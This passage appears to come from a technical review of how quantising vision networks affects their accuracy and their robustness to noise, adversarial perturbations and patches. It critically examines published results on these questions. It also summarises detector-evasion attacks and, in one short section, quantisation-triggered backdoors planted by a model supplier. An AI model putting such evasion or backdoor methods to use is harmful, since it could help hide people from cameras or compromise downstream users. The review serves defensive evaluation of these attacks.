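Karimov and colleagues also degraded the test images. Low contrast and heavy JPEG compression lowered most models' mAP by less than 2% at any precision. Medium blur usually lowered it by 11 to 15%, and noise lowered it the most. Their low noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 30 brightness levels out of 256, and their medium noise 35 to 55.

Under low noise, the nano model lost 24.5% of its mAP at FP32 and 29.4% at INT8. The two versions have different clean scores, so the larger percentage at INT8 does not necessarily mean a larger drop in mAP. The next table converts the percentages back into mAP.

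| Test images | Nano, FP32 | Nano, INT8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.5 | 33.3 | 7.2 |
| Medium blur | 35.2 | 28.9 | 6.3 |
| Low noise | 30.6 | 23.5 | 7.1 |
| Medium noise | 16.5 | 13.1 | 3.4 |
| Half the images damaged, various ways | 37.3 | 30.7 | 6.6 |

The gap between the two versions was 7.2 points without noise and 7.1 with low noise. The noise lowered both scores by about ten points, which is a larger share of the lower score.

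With the extra-large model, however, medium noise widened the gap from 3.1 to 6.2 points, so in that case quantisation did make the detector more fragile. Hasan and Peng also found no consistent pattern when they applied 23 kinds of image damage to their crowd counters. INT8 changed the networks' robustness more than FP16 did, sometimes improving it and sometimes reducing it. They measured accuracy on an A100 data-centre card, and warn that relative losses depend heavily on the clean score.

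### Calibrating on damaged images

Karimov and colleagues also tried calibrating on a set of 1,000 images, half of them damaged, to keep noisy images from causing extra clipping.

Changing the calibration images made almost no difference to the nano and small models. The small and medium models kept the same clean mAP to four decimal places, which suggests that TensorRT chose nearly the same ranges from both sets of images.

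The new calibration raised the extra-large model's mAP only under medium noise, from 34.0 to 36.2. Both versions scored 45.5 under low noise, 44.2 under blur and 48.0 on the mixed set. Relative loss still fell in those three conditions because the new calibration had lowered the model's clean mAP from 52.0 to 50.3. The lower clean mAP also explains part of the fall in relative loss under medium noise, from 34.7% to 28.1%.

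Under low noise, the new calibration increased the medium model's loss from 17.2% to 22.0% and reduced the large model's from 18.4% to 12.9%. Under medium noise, it changed neither. Karimov and colleagues don't explain these results, and with only one calibration run per model, the differences could be due to chance.

### When every score rounds to zero

Some quantised detectors return no boxes. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a cucumber-detecting version of YOLO26n on a Raspberry Pi 4. Converting the whole network to INT8 cut the detection time from 1,929 to 793 milliseconds, but the detector then found nothing in any image.

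The cause was the detection head, which puts box coordinates and scores into one block of numbers. The software gave that block a single scale. Coordinates run up to 640 and scores only up to 1, so the 256 levels are spaced 640/255, or about 2.5, apart. The highest possible score, 1.0, is 0.4 of a step and rounds to zero. The coordinates are off by only about a pixel, but no box can pass the confidence threshold. In Kaur and colleagues' model, the step was 7.71.

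Better calibration can't solve this. Recording scores in steps of 0.01 would require the range to end at 2.55, and clipping would then squeeze every box into the top-left corner of the image.

A user's post on the Ultralytics forum, *Quantization issue with YOLO26n → RKNN on RADXA5B*, describes the same symptom on a board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip. The INT8 model returned coordinates, but every score was 0.0. Every coordinate in the posted output is a whole multiple of 3.203, which shows the quantisation step. A score of 1.0 is less than a third of that step, so it would round to 0.

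Kaur and colleagues link the failure to detectors without NMS. A reply in another forum thread, *Export with int8 quantization gives 0 at the output*, also says that these models don't work with static quantisation, whereas YOLOv8 and YOLO11 do. But the conventional head also outputs coordinates and scores together, and a blog post by the software company Cloudflight, *Quantized YOLO for Edge Solutions*, reports that this corrupted YOLOv7's output. The failure depends on whether the export software rescales or separates the coordinates and scores.

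One remedy is to leave the head at full precision. When Kaur and colleagues did this, the detector found the fruit in every image again, but detection took 1,406 milliseconds, so the speed-up fell from 2.43 to 1.37 times. They didn't measure mAP, but the average error in the cucumbers' measured length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 centimetres, which could be chance in a test with seven cucumbers.

A chip that accepts only integers needs another solution. EdgeFirst's *YOLOv8 Detection*, the documentation for a set of ready-made models, describes two changes. The conversion software divides the coordinates by the image size, so they also run from 0 to 1, and it puts boxes and scores into separate outputs, each with its own scale. With both changes, the INT8 nano model reached 32.5 mAP, compared with 35.8 at full precision. The INT8 score may be slightly inflated, because EdgeFirst took its calibration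 images from the same COCO set it used for testing.

These changes restore the scores but don't make the boxes more precise. One step of 1/255 still equals 2.5 pixels in a 640-pixel image, so rounding can move a coordinate by up to 1.25 pixels. This affects small and distant objects most. If a box 12 pixels square shifts by 1.25 pixels both sideways and down, its IoU with the original is 0.67, which fails six of the ten IoU thresholds in mAP50-95, whereas a box 200 pixels square keeps an IoU of 0.975 and passes all ten.

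Cloudflight compared several fixes on YOLOv8n, though it gives few details of its tests. The model scored 37.3 at full precision and 8.1 in INT8 with faulty scaling. Correcting the scaling raised the INT8 score to 32.9, and also keeping the final calculations in floating point raised it to 35.2.

### Losses on real boards

Sapkota and Karkee write that INT8 versions of YOLO26 keep nearly the same mAP as the originals, but measurements on embedded boards are less favourable. In *YOLO26 at ~5 W*, a report on a personal website, Dubinsky (2026) tested the model on the full COCO validation set. The hardware was a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L accelerator and a Jetson AGX Orin configured to imitate the smaller Orin Nano. Jabbar and colleagues tested five other compact detectors on a Jetson Nano. The YOLO26 rows give mAP50-95 and the others give mAP50, so the two groups can be compared only roughly,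 and only in the last column.

| Detector | Hardware | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | Hailo-8L | 40.2 | 37.5 | 7% |
| YOLO26s | Hailo-8L | 47.7 | 45.1 | 5% |
| YOLO26m | Hailo-8L | 52.4 | 50.2 | 4% |
| YOLO26m, head in FP16 | Jetson AGX Orin | 52.4 | 46.8 | 11% |
| YOLOv5s | Jetson Nano | 46.2 | 43.0 | 7% |
| EfficientDet-D0 | Jetson Nano | 42.8 | 40.1 | 6% |
| SSD, MobileNetV2 | Jetson Nano | 40.1 | 37.6 | 6% |
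| SSD-Lite, MobileNetV3 | Jetson Nano | 41.5 | 39.7 | 4% |
| NanoDet-m | Jetson Nano | 38.5 | 37.4 | 3% |

The medium YOLO26 lost 2.2 points on the Hailo chip and 5.6 on the Jetson, even though the Jetson version kept its head in FP16. The loss depends on the conversion as well as the model, so an INT8 score from one board is a poor guide to the score on another. On the Jetson, FP16 lost no accuracy, but INT8 was 25% faster.

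Jabbar and colleagues give different figures in their text and table for some of the losses from quantisation, so one-point differences between their detectors mean little. Quantisation-aware training recovered most of the loss for YOLOv5s, which reached 45.3.

Some of the accuracy lost on a board doesn't come from rounding. In *yolo26n hailo L8*, Dubinsky describes a first attempt on the Hailo-8L that scored 31.5. The score rose to 37.1 in a new version of the program that, as in training, added borders to each image to preserve its proportions (letterboxing) instead of stretching it. The Android study found that image classifiers lost 0.8 to 1.8% of their accuracy from moving to LiteRT, Google's software for running models on phones, before any quantisation.

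### Why small models often lose more

Every output of a layer is a sum of many products, each with a small rounding error. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of products, while the sum can grow in proportion to that number. A layer with four times as many channels can then have half the relative error. A nano model has narrow layers, so its errors cancel less.

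Depthwise convolutions, which many compact detectors use, make this worse because each output is a sum of only nine products. The range of weights can also differ greatly between their channels. If one channel's weights run from −5 to 5 and another's from −0.05 to 0.05, a shared 8-bit scale has a step of 0.039, so the second channel's weights can only be −0.039, 0 or 0.039. Giving each channel its own scale avoids this, and it raised Cloudflight's INT8 YOLOv8n from 32.9 to 33.9. Sapkota and Karkee attribute YOLO11's better accuracy after quantisation partly to its use of fewer depthwise convolutions.

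*Bit Efficient Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests the network's shallowness as another cause of the 13% loss it found in Tiny-YOLO, an early compact detector. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary depth alone.

Small detectors can lose little accuracy when quantised. NanoDet-m had the lowest full-precision score of the five detectors on the Jetson Nano and lost the least. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector designed for microcontrollers whose mAP50 on PASCAL VOC fell only from 25.8 to 25.5 in INT8, measured on an ordinary processor. In the Android study, static INT8 lowered YOLOv8's score by between 6.1 and 7.5 points at all five sizes. The smaller versions lost a larger share of their accuracy, but the loss in points showed no clear trend with size.

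The conversion method can matter more than model size. *Q-YOLO* (2023) reports almost no loss for YOLOv5 at 8 bits, without retraining, when the ranges are chosen more carefully. *MicroQonv* (2026) trains the nano versions of YOLOv8 and YOLO26 in an 8-bit format that gives each small block of numbers its own scale. Both models stayed within 0.8 points of full precision, whereas YOLO12's nano version lost 7.2 points with ordinary static INT8.

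## Does low precision protect against faint pixel perturbations?

Rounding discards small differences, so a quantised network might ignore a faint perturbation. In 2018, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa reported that classifiers with one-bit weights and activations resisted attacks better than full-precision ones. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre doubted this result. The earlier team tested only on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and rounded at random, which can disrupt an attack without making the network safer. Nearly all the later experiments also used image classifiers.

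### What rounding does to a small change

The 8-bit layer in the earlier example has a step of 0.02, so an activation of 1.234 rounds to 1.24. If an attack raises it by 0.008, to 1.242, it still rounds to 1.24, and rounding has removed the change. An activation of 1.245 also rounds to 1.24, but the same attack raises it to 1.253, which rounds to 1.26, so rounding has increased the change from 0.008 to 0.02.

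If activations are spread evenly between the levels, 0.008/0.02 = 40% of them cross a boundary. The average change is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, the same as before rounding. If the next layer adds up 1,000 such activations, the attack raises their sum by 8.0 without rounding. The table shows what happens with rounding, with the spread given as one standard deviation.

| Bits | Step | Activations that change | Size of each change | Change in the sum |
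|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 40% | 0.02 | 8.0 ± 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 2.4% | 0.34 | 8.0 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.5% | 1.7 | 8.0 ± 3.7 |

Almost all of the attack survives quantisation to 8 bits. At 2 bits, the average effect is the same, but the effect on any one image is hard to predict, so an attacker has more trouble fine-tuning the perturbation.

The pixels of an ordinary image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a network that rounds its input to those 256 levels removes any change smaller than half a level but leaves a change of 8 levels intact. This may explain a pattern in *David and Goliath* (2024), which tested perturbations made on 32-bit classifiers against 16-bit and 8-bit integer versions. As the perturbation grew, the accuracy of the 16-bit version fell smoothly, while that of the 8-bit version fell in jumps, and only after the perturbation had passed a certain size.

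Rounding the image much more coarsely has a stronger effect. *TREND* (2020) compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Perturbations transferred poorly to networks whose input had only one or two bits per value. Rounding this coarsely would also discard much of the detail a detector needs to find a distant pedestrian.

### Growth from layer to layer

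A perturbation passes through dozens of layers, and each can enlarge it. If every layer increases a difference by 30%, a change of 0.008 grows to 0.11 after ten layers. That is more than five 8-bit steps, which is too much for rounding to remove.

Lin, Gan and Han studied this growth in *Defensive Quantization* (2019). According to Bernhard and colleagues, they found that rounding can shrink or enlarge a perturbation, depending on its size and the number of bits. They therefore tried to control the growth during training by adding a penalty that keeps each layer's Lipschitz constant low. This constant is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. The penalty pushes the layer's weights towards an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of its input unchanged. If every layer had a constant of 1, the change of 0.008 would still be at most 0.008 after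 ten layers.

Limiting the growth should help a full-precision network too, so any gain in robustness can't be attributed to the rounding alone. Bernhard and colleagues also point out that Lin and colleagues demonstrated the shrinking and enlarging with only one attack, the single-step FGSM, in a white-box setting.

### Five attacks on networks with one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues trained small convolutional classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of street-level photographs of house numbers. They used quantisation-aware training with 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits, and left the first and last layers at full precision.

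The five attacks differ in how they choose the perturbation. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and BIM takes 100 smaller ones, much like PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) uses gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label. SPSA and ZOO don't use gradients. SPSA changes all the pixels at random and compares the outputs, while ZOO changes one pixel value at a time. FGSM, BIM and SPSA could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels, but CW and ZOO had no fixed limit.

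The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 of networks with both weights and activations quantised. In the last two columns, the attacker made the perturbation on the full-precision network.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit | 1-bit, transferred | 4-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 79 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 | 58 | 40 |
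| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 | 64 | 26 |
| CW | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 64 | 32 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 23 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 83 |

SPSA cut the 1-bit network's accuracy to 16%, although the network looks very robust when tested only with FGSM and BIM under the same perturbation limit. The 2-bit and 4-bit networks were about as easy to fool as the full-precision one.

In the FGSM row, perturbations made on the full-precision network lowered the 1-bit network's accuracy to 58%, while those made with the 1-bit network's own gradients lowered it only to 66%. An attacker with more information should not do worse. The likely explanation is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack.

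ZOO's failure shows that masking can affect even an attack that doesn't use the network's own gradients. ZOO estimates the slope by moving one pixel value slightly up and then slightly down. When activations are rounded, the output often stays the same, so the estimated slope is zero. Sometimes an activation jumps to the next level, and the estimate is enormous. SPSA is less affected by such jumps. When Bernhard and colleagues quantised only the weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% at every bit-width, which suggests that rounding the activations caused the failure.

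The 1-bit networks may have some real resistance. On SVHN, the 1-bit network kept 40% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 1% for the full-precision network. CW lowered the 1-bit network's accuracy to 6%, but needed larger changes. It is unclear whether a better attack would close that gap within the 0.03 limit.

### Why attacks lose strength between bit-widths

The transferred attacks were much weaker. BIM left the 4-bit network with 26% accuracy when the attacker computed the perturbation on the full-precision network, but only 6% when the attacker used the 4-bit network itself. Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference.

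The first is quantisation shift. A clean value and its attacked version can round to the same level, as in the 1.234 example, which cancels the change. An attacker who works on a different bit-width can't tell where those levels are.

The other is gradient misalignment, where the two networks' gradients point in different directions. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Bernhard and colleagues found values close to 0 between their full-precision and quantised networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) later reported that the similarity for pixel-level attacks fell to 0.079 at 2 bits.

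If every pixel matters equally, a similarity of 0.079 means that 54% of the pixel changes push the second network's score in the direction the attacker intends, while the other 46% push it the opposite way. For the earlier pedestrian, detected with a confidence of 0.90, a perturbation that lowers the confidence to 0.17 on the attacker's own model would lower it only to 0.87 on the other. But similarity on clean images may understate the danger, since the transferred attacks, excluding ZOO, still cut the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to between 23% and 40%.

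Low precision probably did not cause all of this loss. Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately, and separately trained networks differ even at the same precision. The transferred BIM attack left 27% accuracy in networks with 4-bit weights and full-precision activations, and 26% when the activations also had 4 bits. Rounding the activations therefore gave no extra protection, which supports this view. The comparison lacks a second, separately trained full-precision network to show how much an attack weakens with no change in precision.

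When a camera runs a public detector converted by post-training quantisation, its weights are just rounded versions of the public model's. Perturbations should therefore transfer from the full-precision detector to its INT8 conversion more easily than these results suggest.

How well an attack transfers also varies with the task. In *David and Goliath*, PGD transferred much better on Visual Wake Words, where the network decides whether a person is in the picture, than on CIFAR-10 or a set of coffee images. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) uses a quantised model to make perturbations that transfer better.

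Bernhard and colleagues tried to use poor transfer as a defence. They ran the full-precision network together with the four quantised ones, and accepted a prediction on CIFAR-10 only if at least four of the five agreed. The ensemble gave a prediction for 87% of clean images, and 90% of those predictions were correct. When they used the full-precision network to make the perturbations, 60% of the CW perturbations and 44% of the BIM ones did no harm, but these figures count every image on which the ensemble gave no prediction as unharmed. In a detector, giving no prediction could mean a missing box, which would help someone hide from a camera. The ensemble also needs enough memory for five networks, and Bernhard and colleagues concede that it offers no protection against an attacker who knows how it works.

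### Larger changes for the same result

Five years later, Shrestha and Grossmann reached a more favourable conclusion in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024). They attacked 1- to 16-bit networks built with quantisation-aware training and simulated rounding. Each test used 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, and they averaged the results of three runs. The table shows their results for ResNet20, a compact classifier, on CIFAR-10. "Universal" means a single perturbation used for all images.

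| Precision | Accuracy, FGSM (%) | Accuracy, universal (%) | Accuracy, CW (%) | Largest pixel change, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 11.9 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 0.014 |
| 16-bit | 36.7 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 |
| 8-bit | 29.9 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 4-bit | 29.2 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 0.041 |
| 2-bit | 20.6 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.049 |
| 1-bit | 13.7 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.104 |

The CW attack fooled every network almost every time, but it needed larger changes at lower precision. Shrestha and Grossmann count this as a form of resistance, because larger changes are easier to notice. That argument is reasonable at 1 bit, where the largest change rises from about 4 brightness levels to 27. At 8 bits, it rises only to 5, which nobody would see.

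In the FGSM column, the 16-bit network kept three times as much accuracy as the original, which the 1-bit network barely beat. These results don't fit the idea that rounding filters out perturbations, because then the 1-bit network should be the most robust and the 16-bit network, with 65,536 levels, should behave like the original. The training method may explain the results. It limits activations to the range from 0 to 1 and rescales the weights, so the quantised networks differ from the original in more than their rounding.

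The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the real image for as long as the label stays wrong. It uses only the network's predicted labels, so rounding can't hide a gradient from it. On MNIST, it ended further from the original image with the 1-bit network than with the full-precision network, at a distance of 6.3 compared with 5.5. At every other bit-width the distance was between 3.2 and 4.6, which suggests that those networks were easier to fool than the full-precision one. The 2-bit network had kept 56% accuracy under CW, but at least some of that apparent robustness probably came from CW's difficulty in finding a solution.

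Shrestha and Grossmann found in their earlier study of transfer that attacks generally carried over poorly between bit-widths, but that universal perturbations might carry over better.

### Resistance or a blocked gradient?

Guesmi and colleagues compared a full-precision network with versions made by quantisation-aware training (QAT) and post-training quantisation (PTQ). They attacked all three with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

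| Perturbation limit | Full precision | QAT | PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 71.8 |
| 0.015 | 8.0 | 58.6 | 15.5 |
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 52.6 | 8.3 |

Rounding alone can't explain the strong protection that QAT appears to give, because both quantised networks round their values and only the QAT network withstood the attack. Guesmi and colleagues suggest that QAT adapts the network to quantised gradients, whereas PTQ distorts the gradients and makes the network less robust. However, distorted gradients should normally weaken a PGD attack.

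Gradient masking could produce the same results. If the software uses the true gradient of the rounding function, which is zero almost everywhere, PGD has no direction to follow and returns the clean image, so the network appears to resist the attack perfectly. Smaller errors in the gradient would send PGD in poor directions and leave the measured accuracy somewhere between the clean accuracy and the true accuracy under attack.

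Bernhard and colleagues' results make this more plausible. Their 2-bit and 4-bit networks were also trained with QAT, and BIM at a limit of 0.03 left them with 6% accuracy, not 53%. But the two papers may have used very different networks. Guesmi and colleagues don't name the dataset, network or bit-width behind their table, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

Several checks can separate masking from resistance:

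- The tester passes gradients through the rounding step with the straight-through estimator, so that they are approximate but not zero.
- The tester runs attacks that don't need gradients. One is not enough, as ZOO's failure and SPSA's success on the same networks show.
- The tester makes perturbations on the full-precision version and transfers them. If they do more damage than a direct attack, the direct attack isn't working properly.
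- The tester raises the limit until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. At a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can still tell them apart.

The relevant figure is the lowest accuracy under any attack within the same limit, which an average over several attacks hides. Bernhard and colleagues ran the first three checks. Shrestha and Grossmann used attacks with and without gradients, and had tested transfer in their earlier study. For the table above, Guesmi and colleagues report none of the checks and don't say how they calculated the gradients. In a separate comparison of ResNet-34 classifiers at several bit-widths, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes one without gradients. The 2-bit and 4-bit versions kept more accuracy under small perturbations, but lost it faster as the perturbations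 grew.

The same checks cast doubt on the most practical claim in this literature. Ayaz and colleagues reported that their classifier for a microcontroller, with weights limited to three values, scored 80.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 80.8% under both FGSM and PGD. Accuracy rose slightly under attack, so the attacks were not working. The tests limited the total change across all the pixels of an image to 0.6, which is an average of 0.15 brightness levels per pixel for a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels.

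Ayaz and colleagues also ran the Square attack, which needs no gradients, and let it change each pixel by up to 0.6. Changes that large can turn every image grey, so a successful attack would have reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Their network kept 73.6%, and an ordinary ResNet without any defence kept 65.5%. The attack was evidently far from the worst case for either network.

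Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They claim that the training software builds in Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large changes in the output for small changes in the input. But their proof shows only that training calculates the derivatives (the Jacobian) of each layer. Ordinary training does this too, and calculating the derivatives doesn't make them any smaller.

### From classifiers to detectors

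Rounding works the same way whatever a network outputs, so an 8-bit detector should let small changes through much as an 8-bit classifier does, and white-box access should be just as dangerous. The strongest signs of protection came from 1-bit networks, while the embedded detectors described earlier mostly run at 8 bits.

In noise tests by Karimov and colleagues, low noise reduced the mAP of the nano version of YOLO12 by about ten points at either precision. If 8-bit rounding filtered out small disturbances, the INT8 loss should have been clearly smaller. These tests provide some direct evidence from detectors, but they used random noise rather than an optimised attack. The tracking attack by Gu and colleagues did use an optimised perturbation, but the detectors ran in FP16, so the result provides little evidence about INT8.

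Success rates don't carry over, because a detector's failures also depend on its confidence threshold, and quantisation can move scores closer to that threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.25 and conversion to INT8 lowers a distant pedestrian's confidence from 0.30 to 0.27, the margin in logits (the scores before the sigmoid) shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. An attacker can then hide the pedestrian by lowering the logit less than half as much as before. Conversion may also raise the confidence of other objects, making them harder to hide.

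A fair test of a quantised detector would include the same checks for gradient masking. An integer-only chip provides no gradients, so the tester has to calculate them in a simulation and then run the perturbed images on the chip. Otherwise, a difference between the simulation and the hardware could be mistaken for robustness.

### Models that misbehave only after conversion

Quantisation can also create a risk unrelated to altered images. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes models whose weights the supplier has changed so that the models behave normally at full precision but misbehave once the user quantises them. They may lose accuracy generally or contain a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger chosen by the attacker. The paper also tests whether the effect survives when the victim uses a different quantisation method from the one the attacker planned for. Further training removed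 the effect in the paper's experiments. The original model may pass every test, so anyone who downloads a detector and quantises it for a camera should test the quantised version.

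## Does low precision protect against patches?

Rounding should interfere less with a patch than with a faint perturbation. A faint perturbation typically moves an activation by a fraction of a quantisation step, whereas a patch can move an activation by many steps because the attacker may set the patch's pixels to any colour.

### What rounding does to a large change

Suppose three activations in the earlier layer with a range from 0 to 5.1 are zero on the clean image. A faint perturbation raises one of them to 0.008, and a patch raises the other two to 1.2 and 4.0. The table shows their values after rounding.

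| Bits | Step | 0.008 becomes | 1.2 becomes | 4.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.36 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.70 | 3.40 |

The faint change disappears at every bit-width, although over thousands of activations some faint changes do cross a boundary, so their total survives on average. Both of the patch's changes survive. At 4 bits, 1.2 becomes 1.36, and even at 2 bits the next layer receives a strong but distorted signal.

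Clipping could weaken a patch more than rounding does, because the clipping range is set using calibration images, which don't usually contain patches. In the earlier example, where clipping cut an activation from 7.3 to 5.1, the next layer would receive 30% less of the patch's signal.

If rounding were the only change, a patch made at full precision should lose almost none of its effect at 8 bits. Most of the loss should come at 2 bits, where the quantisation step is 85 times as large.

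### The 70% headline

Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique tested this on image classifiers in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They made patches on full-precision networks and applied them to 8-, 5-, 4- and 2-bit versions of the same networks, most of them produced by quantisation-aware training (QAT). They extended the work in their 2025 paper and again in *TriQDef* (2026), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference. *TriQDef* simulated the rounding on A100 data-centre cards.

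The table below gives success rates, in per cent, for three of the patch attacks tested. LAVAN, published in 2018, optimises a patch at random positions on random images. GAP, the method behind the toaster patch, also varies the patch's size and rotation. DPR optimises the patch's shape as well as its colours. On CIFAR-10, the patches in the table measured 6 by 6 pixels, or 3.5% of the image. The other dataset was 1,000 selected images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

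| Network | Images | Patch | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | LAVAN | 86.4 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | LAVAN | 89.0 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | GAP | 84.4 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | GAP | 95.8 | 59.7 | 48.7 | 40.7 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | LAVAN | 98.1 | – | 60.0 | 52.3 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | LAVAN | 89.1 | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.7 |
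| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | DPR | 83.5 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 49.9 |

In Guesmi and colleagues' 2025 paper, patches still worked about half the time at 2 bits, and more often in the easiest setting. The success rate of the GAP patch on VGG-19 fell from 96% to 41%, and that of LAVAN on ResNet-34 with ImageNet from 98% to 52%. The paper's summary gives a rate of over 70% even at 2 bits, which is true of LAVAN on CIFAR-10 but not of these two cases.

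LAVAN and GAP also had different goals, at least in the 2024 experiments. Guesmi and colleagues trained the GAP patch to make the network give every image the same chosen label, which they describe as harder than their main tests. For LAVAN, any wrong label presumably counted. If the chosen label was "truck" and the network labelled a patched image of a cat "frog", the result would count as a success for LAVAN but a failure for GAP. The difference between the two rows therefore doesn't show that LAVAN's pattern survives rounding better.

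Low precision didn't make the LAVAN patch more sensitive to its position. Moving it by 18 pixels in each direction lowered its success on ResNet-56 by 4.0 points at full precision and 3.0 points at 2 bits. Rotating it by 30 degrees lowered its success by about three points at either precision. Larger patches succeeded more often, and a 12 by 12 pixel patch still succeeded on 84.9% of images at 2 bits. But a patch of that size covers 14% of the image, and Guesmi and colleagues report no results for a plain or random patch of the same size, so some of its success may come from hiding the object.

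### Most of the loss comes too early

Only the LAVAN results on CIFAR-10 follow the pattern expected from rounding, in which attack success falls more between 8 and 2 bits than between 32 and 8. On ResNet-56, it fell by 3 points in the first step and by another 10 in the second. With Inception-v3 on ImageNet, it fell by 29 points and then 9, and with DPR on ResNet-34, by 24 and then 9. Something other than coarse rounding must account for a large drop at 8 bits.

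Retraining is one possible explanation, because QAT changes the weights as well as rounding them. The 2024 tests across different networks indicate how much new weights can matter. A GAP patch made on ResNet-56 succeeded on 84.4% of images there, but on only 22.5% with a full-precision ResNet-20. It lost 62 points without quantisation, compared with 36 points on the 2-bit ResNet-56. LAVAN was much less sensitive to the change of network. A patch made on ResNet-20 succeeded on 84.2% of images with the full-precision ResNet-56, two points below a LAVAN patch made on ResNet-56 itself. On CIFAR-10, GAP therefore lost the most success both from a change of network and from QAT.

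Post-training quantisation (PTQ) starts from the same trained weights, so retraining can't explain why patches succeed less often under it. Guesmi and colleagues tested 8-bit PTQ on two vision transformers, Swin-S and DeiT-B, with ImageNet images. LAVAN's success rate fell from 90–94% to 62–65%, and GAP's fell from 84–88% to 59–62%.

Clipping might be responsible, and the experiment's two calibration methods provide a rough test. MinMax covers every value seen during calibration, while Percentile ignores the most extreme values and so clips more. If clipping weakened the patches, they should do worse with Percentile. At 8 bits, LAVAN did 3.3 points worse with Percentile on DeiT-B but 1.6 points better on Swin-S. These differences could be chance, because the 32-bit results also differ between the two methods by up to 3.7 points, even though calibration has no effect on a 32-bit model.

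The results for dynamic quantisation are even harder to explain, because its ranges adapt to each image, so a patch shouldn't cause much extra clipping. On ResNet-56, LAVAN's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 84.0%. On VGG-16, GAP's success rate fell from 96% to 42%, below the 49% it achieved on the 2-bit QAT version. An 8-bit conversion normally computes nearly the same function as the original, so a fall this large suggests some other difference in the test.

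In one comparison, as expected, an 8 by 8 pixel LAVAN patch lost little effectiveness with 8-bit PTQ, which only rounds the weights slightly, and more with 8-bit QAT, which changes them. It succeeded on 88.2% of images at full precision, 85.2% with PTQ and 81.6% with QAT. Transfer also worked in the other direction, with a patch of the same size made on a 4-bit network succeeding on 89.9% of images at full precision.

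### Counting mistakes the network makes anyway

None of the three papers defines the attack success rate. The omission matters because low-bit networks make more mistakes on clean images. In *TriQDef*, ResNet-56 correctly classifies 89.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images at full precision and 78.2% at 2 bits. If every wrong label counted as a success, the 2-bit network would have an attack success rate of 21.8% without any patch.

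If every image the 2-bit network already gets wrong stays wrong with the patch, the patch causes 73.1 − 21.8 = 51.3 points of the errors. The network had labelled 78.2% of images correctly without the patch, so the success rate on those images would be 51.3 / 78.2, or about 66%. The table applies the same correction to other results for the LAVAN patch.

| Network and images | Rate | 32-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
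|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | As reported | 86% | 76% | 73% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Corrected | 85% | 70% | 66% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | As reported | 98% | 60% | 52% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Corrected | 98% | 48% | 35% |

If Guesmi and colleagues counted only images that each network had labelled correctly without the patch, the reported figures need no correction. Otherwise, low precision protected the networks considerably more than the headline implies, particularly on ImageNet.

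A table in the 2024 paper avoids this problem by giving plain accuracy with and without a patch. The patch cut accuracy from 74.5% to 25.7% at both full precision and 2 bits, and from 74.2% to 19.6% at 8 bits. These figures suggest that low precision gives no protection. But Guesmi and colleagues don't name the network, and its clean accuracy barely changes between 32 and 2 bits, unlike the 11-point drop in the later paper.

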